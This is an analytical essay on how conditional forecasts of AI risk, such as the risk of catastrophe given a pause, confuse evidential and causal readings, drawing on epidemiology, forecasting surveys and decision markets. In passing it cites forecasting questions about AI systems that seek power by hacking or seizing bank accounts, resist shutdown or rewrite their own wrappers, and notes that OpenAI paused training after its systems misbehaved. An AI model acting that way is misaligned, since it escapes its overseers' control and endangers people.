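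Much of the benefit comes from preventing avoidable mistakes, such as the badly timed follow-up in the hormone studies. These mistakes are common. *Improving reporting of observational studies of interventions* (Hansford, McAuley and Cashin, 2025) cites a sample of 200 observational drug studies from 2022, 70% of which had at least one bias caused by their design. Researchers using TARGET, a 21-item checklist published in 2025, are asked to describe each part of the imaginary trial and how they imitated it. *Target Trial Emulation and the TARGET Guideline* reports that the checklist also encourages them to state the assumptions behind any causal claim.

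Vart objects that writing "random assignment" in a protocol doesn't make the assignment random, and would rather call the method "approximation". In one comparison of such studies with real trials, 28% of the pairs differed in whether the result was statistically significant, even though the researchers had picked trials that seemed possible to imitate. In the half of pairs where the study could not copy the trial's design closely, only 50% matched on significance. Vart compares this to a coin flip, which seems too harsh, because the results of the studies and trials still had a correlation of 0.53. But the low agreement suggests that a good protocol can't make up for poor data.

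### How strong would the confounder have to be?

When researchers can't remove a confounder, they can still work out how strong it would have to be to explain their result. In 1996, Connors and colleagues estimated that a missing factor would need to make both death and catheterisation six times as likely for a helpful catheter to look harmful.

VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, give a simple general method. It uses two numbers. U is how many times as likely the outcome is when the confounder is present, among people with the same treatment. T is how many times as common the confounder is among treated people as among untreated ones. The most that the confounder can inflate a risk ratio is then:

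B = (U × T) / (U + T − 1)

In one study, babies fed only on formula were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infections as babies fed only on breast milk. The researchers had not adjusted for smoking. If smoking quadrupled the risk of such deaths and was twice as common among the mothers who used formula, then B, the largest factor by which smoking could have inflated the risk ratio, would be 8/5, or 1.6. Dividing 3.9 by 1.6 leaves a risk ratio of 2.4, so smoking could not explain the whole result under those assumptions.

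The E-value answers the question in reverse. It is the smallest value that U and T could both have and still explain away a risk ratio RR completely. Setting U and T both equal to E, and B equal to RR, gives E² = RR × (2E − 1). The solution is:

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For a risk ratio of 3.9, the E-value is about 7.3, so only a very strong confounder could explain away the association. For a risk ratio below 1, the E-value formula uses the inverse.

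The result of Connors and colleagues looks much weaker by this measure. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* recommends taking the square root of the odds ratio when the outcome is common, which turns 1.24 into 1.11 and gives an E-value of about 1.5. A missing factor that made death and catheterisation each 1.5 times as likely could therefore account for the entire apparent harm. This is compatible with the original sixfold figure, which was about making a helpful catheter look harmful, while the E-value is about making a useless one look harmful. But people who read only the sixfold figure could easily have overestimated how secure the finding was. *Sensitivity analysis via the proportion of unmeasured confounding* (2019) uses a different method and similarly finds that the data would no longer establish harm if hidden factors had confounded more than about 5% of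 the patients.

In the alarm example, the risk of catastrophe is 25.9% given a pause and 16.1% given none. The ratio is 1.61, so the E-value is:

1.61 + √(1.61 × 0.61) ≈ 2.6

A reader who sees only those two percentages can ask whether anything plausible is linked that strongly to both pauses and catastrophes. In this example, alarm easily meets that standard. It is 5.5 times as common in worlds with a pause as in worlds without one, and it multiplies the risk of catastrophe by 6 in worlds with a pause and by 5 in worlds without one.

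VanderWeele and Ding note that the same method can test whether confounding might have reversed a result. Imposing a pause actually multiplies the risk by 0.57, from 22% to 12.5%. To make that look like 1.61, a confounder has to inflate the ratio by a factor of 2.8, which requires U and T to be about 5.1 each if they are equal. Alarm is strong enough for this too, because its links of 6 and 5.5 could inflate a ratio by a factor of up to 3.1.

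However, an E-value of 2.6 shows only that a confounder of that strength could produce the apparent harm, not that one exists. VanderWeele and Ding point out that a rare confounder causes less bias than the formula allows for. If alarms almost never happened, they could do little to distort the figures, however strongly they were linked to everything else. The formula also doesn't account for other mistakes, such as counting only pauses that last five years.

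### How a pause differs from a treatment

Much of the medical experience applies to pauses, because governments, like doctors, act when they think the danger is high, sometimes for reasons that outsiders can't see. So the first thing to ask about a conditional forecast, as about a medical study, is what led the people in charge to act.

The catheter only takes measurements, so any benefit depends on how doctors use the readings, which PAC-Man left up to them. Rajaram and colleagues therefore call for studies of whether particular treatment plans based on the readings would help particular patients. A pause similarly only gains time, and its benefit depends on how that time is used. Evidence that badly used pauses achieve nothing would not show that a well-used pause is useless.

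But medicine's remedies depend on having many patients to compare. Connors and colleagues had 5,735, whereas a forecaster of AI catastrophe has only one world to observe. For outcomes smaller than catastrophe, the forecaster could compare companies instead. OpenAI halted training twice in 2026, so one could compare its later safety incidents with those at companies that carried on. However, there are only a few such companies, and they influence one another. OpenAI also halted because its systems had already misbehaved, so confounding by indication would bias the comparison.

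Nobody is likely to assign pauses at random either. If 52 patients could not join a small trial because their doctors felt obliged to use a catheter, it is hard to imagine a government deciding at random whether to halt a major industry in an emergency.

Intensive care doctors measure severity with scores based on blood pressure, breathing and blood tests, and researchers have checked these scores against many deaths. Sjoding and colleagues found that even scores of this kind can be too inaccurate to remove the bias. No comparable score exists for how close the world is to an AI catastrophe, and nobody could check one in the same way without a record of many catastrophes.

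Extinction is also a difficult outcome to study. Medical researchers can count deaths only because they outlive their patients, but nobody would survive human extinction to record it. The records would therefore show no extinctions, with or without a pause, whatever effect pauses have. Later trials exposed the mistake about hormones, but a mistake about whether pauses prevent extinction might never be discovered.

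A forecaster has one advantage over an epidemiologist, who cannot find out what a doctor in 1990 thought of a patient's chances if the doctor never wrote it down. The forecaster's P(doom | pause) comes from her own beliefs, so she can ask herself why she expects a pause to happen and what those reasons imply about the danger.

### Writing down the trial

She can also borrow the protocol of a target trial, even though nobody could run it. The trial might look like this:

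| Part of the protocol | An imaginary trial of a pause |
|---|---|
| Eligible worlds | Every way the world might be on 1 January 2027, given what she knows now |
| Policies | A two-year halt to large training runs at every major AI company, or no halt and the laws already in force |
| Assignment | A coin toss that nobody can influence |
| Follow-up | From 1 January 2027 to the end of 2050 in both groups |
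| Outcome | Human extinction or a comparably irreversible loss caused by AI |
| Comparison | The risk in worlds assigned a halt, minus the risk in the others |

Her estimates for the two groups are interventional because a coin toss decides the assignment. Counting from the same day in both groups also avoids the timing mistake. The last row requires deciding how to count worlds where companies evade the halt. Similarly, in PAC-Man, doctors inserted the catheter in only 486 of the 519 patients assigned to have one. A legislator would usually want to count every world assigned a halt, since she can pass a law but can't guarantee that companies will obey it.

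The next step is to list how a real decision to pause would differ from the coin toss. A real pause might follow an accident, an election or a private warning from a company. For each event, the forecaster can estimate how much more common it is in worlds with a pause, and how much it changes the risk. If both numbers are close to 1, her evidential and interventional figures should be similar. If they are as large as in the alarm example, she should not substitute one figure for the other.

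A trial could enrol all worlds, or only those in which an alarm has already appeared. Either would measure the effect of imposing a pause, but a legislator deciding today, before any alarm, needs the results from the trial of all worlds. If an alarm appears and she has to decide again, she needs the results from the trial of alarmed worlds.

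## Which reading do forecasters of AI risk give?

People who publish conditional forecasts of AI risk seldom say which reading they mean, so readers have to infer it from the wording of the question and any reasons the forecasters gave. On that basis, some of the best-known figures are evidential, and others mix the two readings.

### A workshop on AI policy

In 2023 the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind that year's open letter calling for a six-month pause, held a two-day workshop on reducing AI risk. About 20 forecasters and subject experts took part, though only five or six answered a typical question. Most questions were about either how likely a policy was if some event happened first, or how likely a dangerous development was with and without a policy.

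The participants clearly expected alarm about AI to lead to restrictions. They gave the United States a 30% chance of restricting the computing power used to train AI by 2025 if a "moderate AI catastrophe" happened first, and a 10% chance otherwise. They repeatedly explained that a warning shot would win support for policies that politicians were not yet willing to consider. Someone who accepted these estimates and gave such a catastrophe a 50% chance should have raised that to 75% on learning that the restrictions had passed.

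This link biases the risk given a policy only if the alarm is also a sign of danger, and a moderate catastrophe was a weak sign. To count as one, an event needed only to prompt a public statement of concern from one senior official in a permanent member of the UN Security Council. The participants thought this had an 80% chance of happening by 2030, and that AI had a 2% chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity by then. Any disaster that large would also count as a moderate catastrophe, so learning that a moderate one had happened by 2030 could raise the 2% to at most 2.5%. A rarer and more frightening event would be stronger evidence of danger.

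The participants also developed a story in which a pause follows an alarm. In "The Pause Perdures", one of four scenarios for 2030, terrorists use a language model to hack and blackmail politicians in five countries. Several politicians kill themselves and one is assassinated. The news coverage leads governments to cooperate, and the United States negotiates a treaty that bans very large training runs.

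The alarm in this story is about misuse, so it would be little evidence that AI systems will pursue goals of their own. The story also has China at least five years behind, only four groups able to build the most advanced models, and governments able to track chips and shut them down remotely. Those conditions would make AI easier to control even without a treaty. A forecaster who has this story in mind may therefore give a risk "given a pause" that is too low for a pause imposed on a world without these advantages.

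### Inferring that a policy works

The workshop's best-known pair of figures is about recursive self-improvement. In 2023 people had begun to build "agents" by wrapping a language model in a program that let it work through many steps, and some worried that such agents would rewrite their own wrappers. One proposed policy would stop models from calling themselves through an API, which software uses to send requests to a model. The participants put the chance of self-improvement by this route at 67% with API restrictions and 90% without them. Metaculus concluded that, for anyone worried about such agents, making the policy more likely was "potentially a high impact intervention".

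That conclusion needs the interventional reading, but the same figures could come from a policy that does nothing. Suppose some worlds have cautious governments and companies:

| | Share of worlds | Chance of restrictions | Chance of self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 15% | 30% | 50% |
| Not cautious | 85% | 3% | 95% |

Restrictions have no effect here in either kind of world. Yet the chance of self-improvement is 66% given restrictions and 90% given no restrictions, almost exactly the figures the participants gave. If a legislator imposed restrictions in both kinds of world, the chance would be 88%, the same as if she prevented them.

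Restrictions could also lower the chance of self-improvement by more than the conditional figures suggest. Suppose half of all worlds have an accident, and an accident triples the chance of restrictions, as the participants expected it would for limits on computing power. Suppose also that after an accident, the chance of self-improvement is 98% without restrictions and 72% with them, and that if there is no accident, it is 82% without restrictions and 52% with them. The conditional figures are again about 67% with restrictions and 90% without, but imposing restrictions would lower the chance to 62%.

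Another problem is visible in the workshop's own numbers. The participants gave API restrictions a 7% chance of becoming policy by 2027. They gave a 5% chance to API restrictions together with export controls, which would ban Americans from openly releasing powerful language models. So in about five-sevenths of the futures with API restrictions, the export controls came too. With both policies, the chance of self-improvement was 60%. For the average over all futures with API restrictions to be 67%, the chance with API restrictions alone must be about 85%:

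(5/7) × 60% + (2/7) × 85% ≈ 67%

By this estimate, most of the 23-point difference depends on a second policy that usually accompanies the first. A legislator who could pass only the API restrictions should expect the chance to fall from 90% to about 85%, even before allowing for accidents or caution. The 85% is rough because medians from small groups may not be exactly consistent with each other, but Metaculus could have asked forecasters for this number directly.

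Some of the participants' reasoning was causal. They thought limits on computing power would raise the chance of having more than ten leading AI developers in 2030 from 51% to 68%, partly because the top companies could no longer race ahead. API restrictions also have an obvious mechanism, since a model that can't call itself would be less able to run experiments on its own wrapper. It is reasonable to think the policy would help somewhat, but the figures don't show how much.

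No one can now check the forecasts that assumed the United States would restrict computing power, either. In a later pair of questions, Metaculus asked when AI would be able to develop AI software if the United States restricted computing power before 2026, and when if it didn't. Twelve forecasters gave July 2028 with restrictions and April 2027 without them. The United States didn't impose the restrictions, so Metaculus annulled the 2028 forecast. The 15-month gap might be the delay that forecasters expected restrictions to cause. But if they also saw restrictions as a sign of rapid progress, they must have expected restrictions to cause a longer delay.

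### Looking for warning signs

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) at the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find the events that would most change people's minds about AI risk. They interviewed 24 people, most of them experts on AI or its risks, and turned their suggestions into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters (people with an excellent forecasting record) and 11 experts worried about AI then rated a selection of the questions. These raters estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction (fewer than 5,000 survivors) by 2100, and how that chance would change if each event happened.

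The method is evidential by design. Interviewers asked people to suppose that an event had happened and to give their "updated probability" of extinction. They also offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the most informative questions, which rewarded people for finding good evidence rather than good policies. McCaslin and colleagues say in a footnote that they did not limit the trees to causal relationships or ask whether people had causes in mind.

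Their guide also tells interviewers to refuse starting figures with conditions such as "If we do nothing from this point on", because they wanted each person's overall probability. The averages, 0.25% for the superforecasters and 16.8% for the experts, therefore reflect whatever protective action people expected.

One question shows why these answers should not be read as effects. Respondents estimated the risk of extinction if, by 2050, developers try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system after it seeks power by, for example, hacking or taking over a bank account. Assuming this event multiplied the superforecasters' estimates by 2.4 on average and the experts' by 1.4. Shutting down a dangerous system is protective, and presumably few respondents thought it would make extinction more likely. Their estimates rose because an attempted shutdown is evidence that a system was dangerous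 enough to need one.

The figure for the opposite case is just as easy to misread. If no such shutdown happens by 2050, the experts multiply their estimate by about 0.6. "No shutdown" covers worlds where no AI seeks power and worlds where developers leave a power-seeking AI running. The reduction makes sense if the experts thought worlds without power-seeking AI were much more common. A law against shutting systems down would lead more developers to leave power-seeking AIs running.

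The two groups moved in opposite directions on another condition, that no "aligned AGI" (a highly capable system that safety researchers also trust) exists by 2070. This condition multiplied the superforecasters' estimates by 0.8 and the experts' by 1.5. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took it as a sign that there would be no AGI at all, which they thought more likely than a world with only misaligned AGI. The groups could therefore have moved in opposite directions even if they agreed completely about what misaligned AGI would do. A government could also impose this condition in very different ways, by banning AGI or by somehow ruining alignment research.

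A few questions included politics in the condition. One combined heavy spending on AI, agreement among experts that alignment is hard, and far less attention to AI safety in Congress than Covid received in 2021. The experts' estimates of the risk were 4.2 times as high under that condition. Political neglect may have caused some of the increase, but the difficulty of alignment would raise the risk however much attention Congress gave it.

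The closest thing to a question about pausing was whether the United States would limit computing power by 2050. The survey's published rankings show how much the answer would change the superforecasters' estimates but not in which direction. The ranking uses a measure called value of information. If c is the event and U is extinction, it is:

VOI = P(c) × KL(P(U | c), P(U)) + P(not c) × KL(P(U | not c), P(U))

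The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability is from another and is positive whether the risk goes up or down. McCaslin and colleagues divide it by the forecaster's maximum, the value she would get from learning for certain whether extinction will happen. Limits on computing power scored 0.13% of the maximum, compared with 1.59% for the shutdown of a power-seeking AI.

The superforecasters may still have thought such limits effective. The formula contains only ordinary conditional probabilities, so a policy scores zero if its benefit exactly offsets the extra risk that its adoption indicates. In the alarm example, when an alarm quadruples the chance of a pause, the question "will there be a pause?" scores almost zero, although imposing a pause would nearly halve the risk. Another possible explanation is that the superforecasters' question counted any legal limit by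 any state or local government, including limits unrelated to AI, so they might not have learned much from a "yes".

### When a sensible answer looks incoherent

McCaslin and colleagues report that forecasters often struggled at first to give consistent answers. Their survey checked that

P(U) > P(U | c) × P(c)

and asked people to revise answers that failed. The chance of extinction must be at least the chance that the event and extinction both happen, so any evidential answer that breaks this rule is a mistake.

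An interventional answer can fail this check without being a mistake. Suppose a company removes a safeguard from a model only if tests show the model to be harmless, which happens 80% of the time. The other 20% of the time, the model is dangerous, and the risk of disaster is 5% with the safeguard and 50% without it. The overall risk is 1%. If someone forced the company to remove the safeguard without looking at the tests, the risk would be 10%. A forecaster who gave 80% for removal and 10% for disaster "if the safeguard is removed" would fail the check, because 80% of 10% is 8%, which is more than the overall risk of 1%.

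McCaslin and colleagues attribute the inconsistent answers to the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. This explanation is probably right for most of the answers, since the survey was mainly about warning signs. But if a survey about policies used the same check, it would push respondents towards the evidential reading and count some correct causal reasoning as errors.

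The answers were also noisy. Two months before the main survey, the superforecasters had given one-minute answers to most of the questions. In the main survey, they spent about 20 minutes on each. The correlation between their two sets of conditional probabilities was 0.92 for events after 2030 but only 0.2 for events up to 2030. A single respondent could also dominate an average. The superforecasters' average multiplier for harm from AI systems locking many people out of their bank accounts, elections or the internet was 13.4, mostly because one of the eight raised an estimate from 0.1% to 10%. With samples this small, a real gap between the two readings could easily go unnoticed.

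### Biological risk

The wording is less consistent in later work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study of 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters. They estimated the risk that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

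The Institute describes this as asking how AI capabilities "would change the risk", which sounds causal, but it reports the result as "conditional on" the test score. A test score can't cause an epidemic, and leaking the answers to a weak model would raise its score without raising the risk. The 1.5% is therefore best understood as evidential, with the score as a sign of an ability that could help people make weapons.

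The Institute and its partner SecureBio then found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched the top team, which most respondents had not expected before 2030. Someone who had put the risk at 1.5% in this case should then have held that estimate, unless the finding also lowered her opinion of the test. That would be reasonable, because if a model can pass while the world looks much as it did before, passing may require less dangerous knowledge than she had assumed.

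For the question about safeguards, the Institute asked respondents to assume that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. The median expert put the annual risk at 1.25%. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies prevented users from bypassing their models' safety rules and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and similar materials to screen customers and orders. The safeguards therefore removed about nine-tenths of the increase from the 0.3% baseline.

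This question is much closer to the interventional reading than the workshop's question about API restrictions was. All respondents assumed the same dangerous ability with and without the safeguards, so the adoption of safeguards could not be a sign of how capable AI had become. Holding capability fixed adjusts for the main confounder, but answers under the two readings could still differ. The Institute describes the measures as "in place", while the abstract of the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, reports the fall as "conditional on the adoption" of them. Neither phrase gives a reason for the adoption. A respondent who imagined that governments and companies were reacting to a failed attack might have expected more would-be attackers, while one who imagined a competent government might have expected better policing too.

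*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a follow-up study, contains both readings and keeps them separate. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the results of a randomized trial and to estimate the risk of a major outbreak in 2028. In the trial, the nonprofit Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt laboratory tasks involved in making a virus, with either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Because the assignment was random, the comparison measures the effect of having the models. The forecasters expected 27% of the novices with language models to complete all three main tasks, and 12% of the others. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

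Trial results change these forecasts by providing evidence about the outbreak risk, not because running a trial affects that risk. After the results came out, 65 of the forecasters answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When Parry and colleagues asked them to assume that a future trial would find a 25% success rate with language models and 5% without, the median was 0.7%.

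Researchers can test an evidential forecast of this kind by waiting for the result and checking whether people believe what they said they would. McCaslin and colleagues suggest doing this for their own questions, starting in 2030. If an event has happened by then, they can ask the same people for a new estimate of extinction risk and compare it with the one those people predicted. This tests only whether people know how they would respond to news, not whether either estimate was accurate. It doesn't test an interventional forecast, because after a pause that followed an alarm, a forecaster's new estimate ought to differ from the one she gave for an imposed pause.

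### Scenarios from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey of its expert panel from May and June. The experts estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would directly cause a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median estimate was 2% if AI progress was slow, meaning that AI was only a capable assistant by 2030, and 10% if AI could match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work by then.

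The 8-point gap between the scenarios may differ from the benefit of slowing AI down. The Institute comes close to equating the two when it describes such scenarios as a way to "partially identify" the extra risk from rapid progress. Many of the panel's reasons were also causal. For example, optimists and pessimists agreed that fast progress leaves less time for governments and society to adapt.

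But the survey's scenarios don't separate progress that is slow because researchers hit a technical barrier from progress that is slow because governments stopped them, so the 2% averages over both. Suppose four-fifths of slow worlds are slow for technical reasons and have a 1% risk, while the rest are slow because of a deliberate halt and have a 6% risk. The average is 2%, but a legislator who orders a halt is trying to create a world of the second kind, where the risk is 6%. The true numbers might be closer together, or a halt might be safer than a technical barrier, which researchers could suddenly overcome.

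The 10% figure for rapid progress also reflects expected policy responses. Some forecasters doubted that a disaster would become so large because they expected warning events to lead to protective rules first. They would presumably put the risk higher if governments did nothing.

In the same survey, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Those who expected this early cited Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model as a sign that AI had become dangerous enough to prompt such action. Like the workshop participants three years before, they reasoned from the danger of AI to the likelihood of government action. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign access to two Anthropic models. The Institute did not count this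 because the company had already released them.

The same difficulty arises in an MIT survey of 272 experts, where the condition already includes policies (MIT, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*). *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the panel still saw a greater than 10% likelihood of catastrophic harm from several sources, including weapons and cyberattacks, "in a scenario with pragmatic mitigations". A pessimist could cite this as evidence that mitigations hardly work, but the experts may have pictured a world that adopted mitigations because it was in trouble.

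A published summary can change the meaning of an unambiguous question. The Forecasting Research Institute presented 23% as its panel's probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. It had asked what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that the rapid scenario best matched what had happened. After critics objected, the Institute restored the original wording in late 2025, as a comment under *Introducing LEAP* explains. Changing "if you learned of a pause" to "if we paused" is a similar mistake, and it is harder to catch because both phrases shorten to "given a pause".

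### Wording the question

Experiments could establish which reading people use by default. But McCaslin and colleagues found little experimental evidence even on how best to ask for conditional forecasts, or on whether people are accurate when they make them. Until someone does those experiments, it is safer to word the question so that only one reading fits. For a two-year halt, the questions might be:

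| Reading | Question |
|---|---|
| Evidential | "On 1 January 2027 you learn that every major AI company has just begun a two-year halt to large training runs. You don't learn why. What is now your probability of an AI catastrophe by the end of 2050?" |
| Interventional | "On 1 January 2027 a lottery with no connection to AI decides whether every major AI company must begin a two-year halt to large training runs. What is the probability of an AI catastrophe by the end of 2050 if the lottery requires a halt, and if it forbids one?" |
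| Interventional, after an alarm | "In 2026 an AI system causes an accident that kills at least 50 people. The same lottery then takes place. What is the probability of a catastrophe under each result?" |
| Counterfactual | "It is 2051. There was no halt in 2027, and AI has caused a catastrophe. What is the probability that a halt in 2027 would have prevented it?" |

Like the coin toss in the imaginary trial of a pause, the lottery keeps the halt from being a sign of how dangerous AI is. But a government that closed an industry by lottery would be unpopular, and companies might defy it. Forecasters might then give a high risk because they expect the halt to fail. The question should therefore include the assumption that companies comply as well as they would with an ordinary law. A simpler version omits the lottery and includes an instruction not to treat the halt as a sign of how dangerous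 AI is. That is easier to picture, but some people will probably treat it as a sign anyway.

Whichever version a survey uses, researchers can check how respondents interpreted each conditional question by then asking how likely it is that a serious AI accident happened before the halt. In the alarm example, the answer would be 84% on the evidential reading and 30% on the interventional one. A respondent who gives a higher probability of an accident under the lottery than without any condition has not understood that the lottery is unconnected to AI.

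Researchers could also give the evidential question to a random half of their respondents and the interventional question to the rest. If the average answers were the same, respondents may have ignored the wording, or they may have seen no connection between pauses and danger. The question about accidents would help to distinguish these explanations. The main obstacle is finding enough respondents, since five or six per question would be far too few. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that participants at a workshop on modelling AI risk discussed using language models to simulate experts, because human experts are scarce and expensive. Simulated experts could answer every version of a question cheaply, but nobody has yet worked out how to check their estimates against what actually happens, and their answers would not show how human forecasters read the question.

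## Can betting markets report the effect of a policy?

A forecaster answering a survey can read "given a pause" as evidential or interventional, but a trader in a betting market is bound by the rules that determine who gets paid and when. Under the usual rules, traders make money by estimating the evidential probability, even if everyone involved wants to know the interventional one.

### How a conditional market works

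A prediction market sells contracts that pay $1 if some event happens. A price of 30 cents suggests that traders collectively put the chance at about 30%. In a conditional market, the bets count only if some condition holds, and otherwise everyone gets their money back. *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022), by the blogger Dynomight, gives the example of a treaty to reduce carbon dioxide emissions. One person stakes $9 that emissions will be higher in ten years if the treaty becomes law, another stakes $1 that they won't, and both get their stakes back if the treaty never becomes law.

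Consider a trader who pays p for a $1 contract of this kind. If the condition fails, she breaks even. If it holds, she gains 1 − p when the event happens and loses p when it doesn't. Her average profit is therefore:

P(condition) × [P(event | condition) − p]

The trader's expected profit is zero when p equals P(event | condition). Worlds where the condition fails don't affect her profit, because she gets her money back in them. In the alarm example, she would pay up to 26 cents for a contract on catastrophe given a pause and up to 16 cents for one given no pause, assuming she expects to collect. Even if she is certain that pausing makes the world safer, she would lose money by setting her prices on that basis.

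Dynomight also describes a 2022 market, run with points instead of money, on whether anyone would launch a nuclear weapon in combat that year. It implied an 18% chance of a launch if NATO declared a no-fly zone over any part of Ukraine, and 5.4% if it didn't. Much of this gap probably reflected the danger of NATO and Russian planes shooting at each other. A declaration would also have shown that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than they seemed, and so more likely to take other risks. The prices can't separate these two explanations.

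### Letting prices guide decisions

In 1999, the economist Robin Hanson proposed using conditional markets to advise decision-makers. His slides *Conditional Markets* (2002) give the example of a government that is considering moving troops and compares the price of "war" given a troop movement with the price given none. Open Philanthropy (2014) records two more of his ideas. An aid organisation could compare projects by how much traders expect each to reduce deaths, and shareholders could see what traders expect a company's stock to be worth if its chief executive leaves.

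Markets like these are called decision markets. Hanson later gave the name "futarchy" to a form of government based on them. Voters would choose a measure of national welfare, and the government would adopt policies when market prices indicated they would raise it. The appeal is that anyone who knows something useful can profit by trading on it, and people who are confidently wrong lose money.

### The objection

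*Prediction Markets are Confounded* (Anders_H, 2015) gives an example in which market prices favor one option even though the choice makes no difference. Americans must elect either Hillary Clinton or Jeb Bush, and they want to avoid a nuclear attack by North Korea. The example has seven equally likely states of the world. Kim Jong Un stays in power in four, and rebels overthrow him in three. Only Kim would attack, and he does so in two of his four states, whoever is president.

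Clinton wins in two of the four states where Kim survives, but in only one of the other three. An attack happens in one of the three states where she wins and in one of the four where Bush wins. The market's probability of an attack is therefore 1/3 given Clinton and 1/4 given Bush, although it would be 2/7 if somebody installed either candidate. Every trader can know all this and still bet the same way, so the problem is not ignorance or manipulation.

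One solution is to adjust for the confounder by running separate markets for worlds with and without Kim, plus another on whether he survives. Anders_H doubts this is practical. Ten yes-or-no confounders would produce 1,024 combinations, and each combination would need a market for each candidate. Nearly all of these markets would end in refunds. People would also disagree about what the confounders were.

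Choosing dates carefully can rule out reverse causation. If traders bet on whether a company will fire its chief executive next month and on its stock price two years later, a later fall in the price can't have caused the firing. But Dynomight points out that a confounder can come before both. Suppose the chief executive is terrible, and the company has a new owner who may hate him enough to fire him and then wreck the company out of spite. A firing would be evidence of that hatred, so traders would expect a lower stock price given a firing, even if the firing itself helped.

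### Putting the market in charge

If the prices alone determined the decision, nobody's private motives or secret information could influence it. In June 2025 Dynomight argued that the bias would remain even then, because the prices themselves carry information.

Suppose a bent coin is equally likely to have a 20% or a 60% chance of landing heads, so the overall chance of heads is 40%. A contract pays $1 for heads, but a machine will first measure the coin, and the seller will cancel the bet if the chance of heads is below 50%. The contract is now worth 60 cents, because the bet only goes ahead if the coin has a 60% chance of heads. Replacing the machine with a market has a similar but weaker effect, because other traders may know more about the coin than the buyer does, which makes the bet more likely to go ahead if the chance of heads is 60%.

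Dynomight then argued that no change to the payouts could fix this. The payout can depend in any way on what a trader pays, the final market price and the outcome, except that she gets her money back whenever the final price is below some threshold. Suppose two traders both think there is a 50% chance that the price will reach the threshold, and a 70% chance of heads if it does. If it doesn't, one puts the chance of heads at 30% and the other at 10%, so their overall estimates are 50% and 40%. They disagree only about cases in which both would get their money back, so any such payout rule gives them the same expected return. They will therefore pay the same price, and an observer can't tell from it which of them thinks heads is more likely overall.

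The proof is sound, but it assumes that a low price always cancels the bets. It also concerns what one trader will pay before the market closes, and doesn't show that the final prices must lead to the wrong choice.

### Bailey's two coins

Dynomight had also described a case in which traders would pay more for the worse option. Bolton Bailey, a user of the play-money betting site Manifold, turned it into a real market in 2025. The rules, which Hanson quotes in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, were:

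- Coin A lands heads 60% of the time.
- Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails.
- Everyone learns which kind of coin B is 24 hours before the markets close.
- After the close, the coin with the higher price gets flipped, and its contracts pay $1 for heads. Traders in the other coin get their money back.

Anyone who had to choose a coin at the start should have chosen A. But *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* (2025), an article from the site's newsletter, reports that B's price quickly rose to about 90 cents. Another user created more markets based on the first two to try to correct the price, but the gap remained.

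The reason is that traders could buy B and expect a refund if it turned out to be the bad kind. Let q be the chance that B's market gets cancelled if B always lands tails. A buyer who pays p receives $1 in the 59% of cases where B always lands heads. In the other 41%, she gets p back with probability q and otherwise gets nothing. She breaks even if:

p = 0.59 + 0.41 × q × p

Solving for p gives:

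p = 0.59 / (1 − 0.41q)

If cancellation is impossible, B is worth 59 cents, and if it is certain, B is worth the full dollar. A q of just over 4% is enough to make B more expensive than A. A price of 90 cents implies that q is about 84%, so traders seem to have left a 16% chance that B would be flipped even after everyone knew it would land tails. (This assumes that B is certain to be flipped if it always lands heads. Hanson's version allows for the same rate of mistakes in both cases, which would make that rate about 14%.)

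The Manifold article calls the experiment an artificial edge case and compares it to gerrymandering, a real fault of elections that doesn't make democracy worthless. Traders in the experiment knew the exact odds, that decisive information would arrive before the market closed, and that prices alone would settle the choice. Real policies rarely come with exact odds, but traders can still expect to know more by the time of a decision, and that expectation is what moved the price in the experiment.

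The article also describes a market that chose moves in rock-paper-scissors against a user who had secretly committed to each move beforehand. The market won 4–3, which is hard to distinguish from luck.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson accepts that B's price was badly biased. He calls the problem "decision selection bias" and says he has discussed it since 1999. In his account, it occurs only if new information appears after traders set a price and someone then uses that information to make the decision. Otherwise, traders learn nothing more about the outcome from knowing the decision.

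In Bailey's market, the final prices were not biased, because everyone knew by then what kind of coin B was. Only someone who had acted on the earlier prices would have made a mistake. Dynomight replied with a version in which the bias lasts until the decision. Each day, someone draws a random number from 1 to 30. A 1 ends the market immediately, a 2 reveals which kind of coin B is, and any other number changes nothing. The end and the revelation are equally likely to come first, so q is one-half and B should trade at 74 cents. If the market ends before the revelation, B gets flipped even though A is the better coin. That lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point, but the loss could be much larger. If B had only a 45% chance of always landing heads, it would still trade at 62 cents and beat A.

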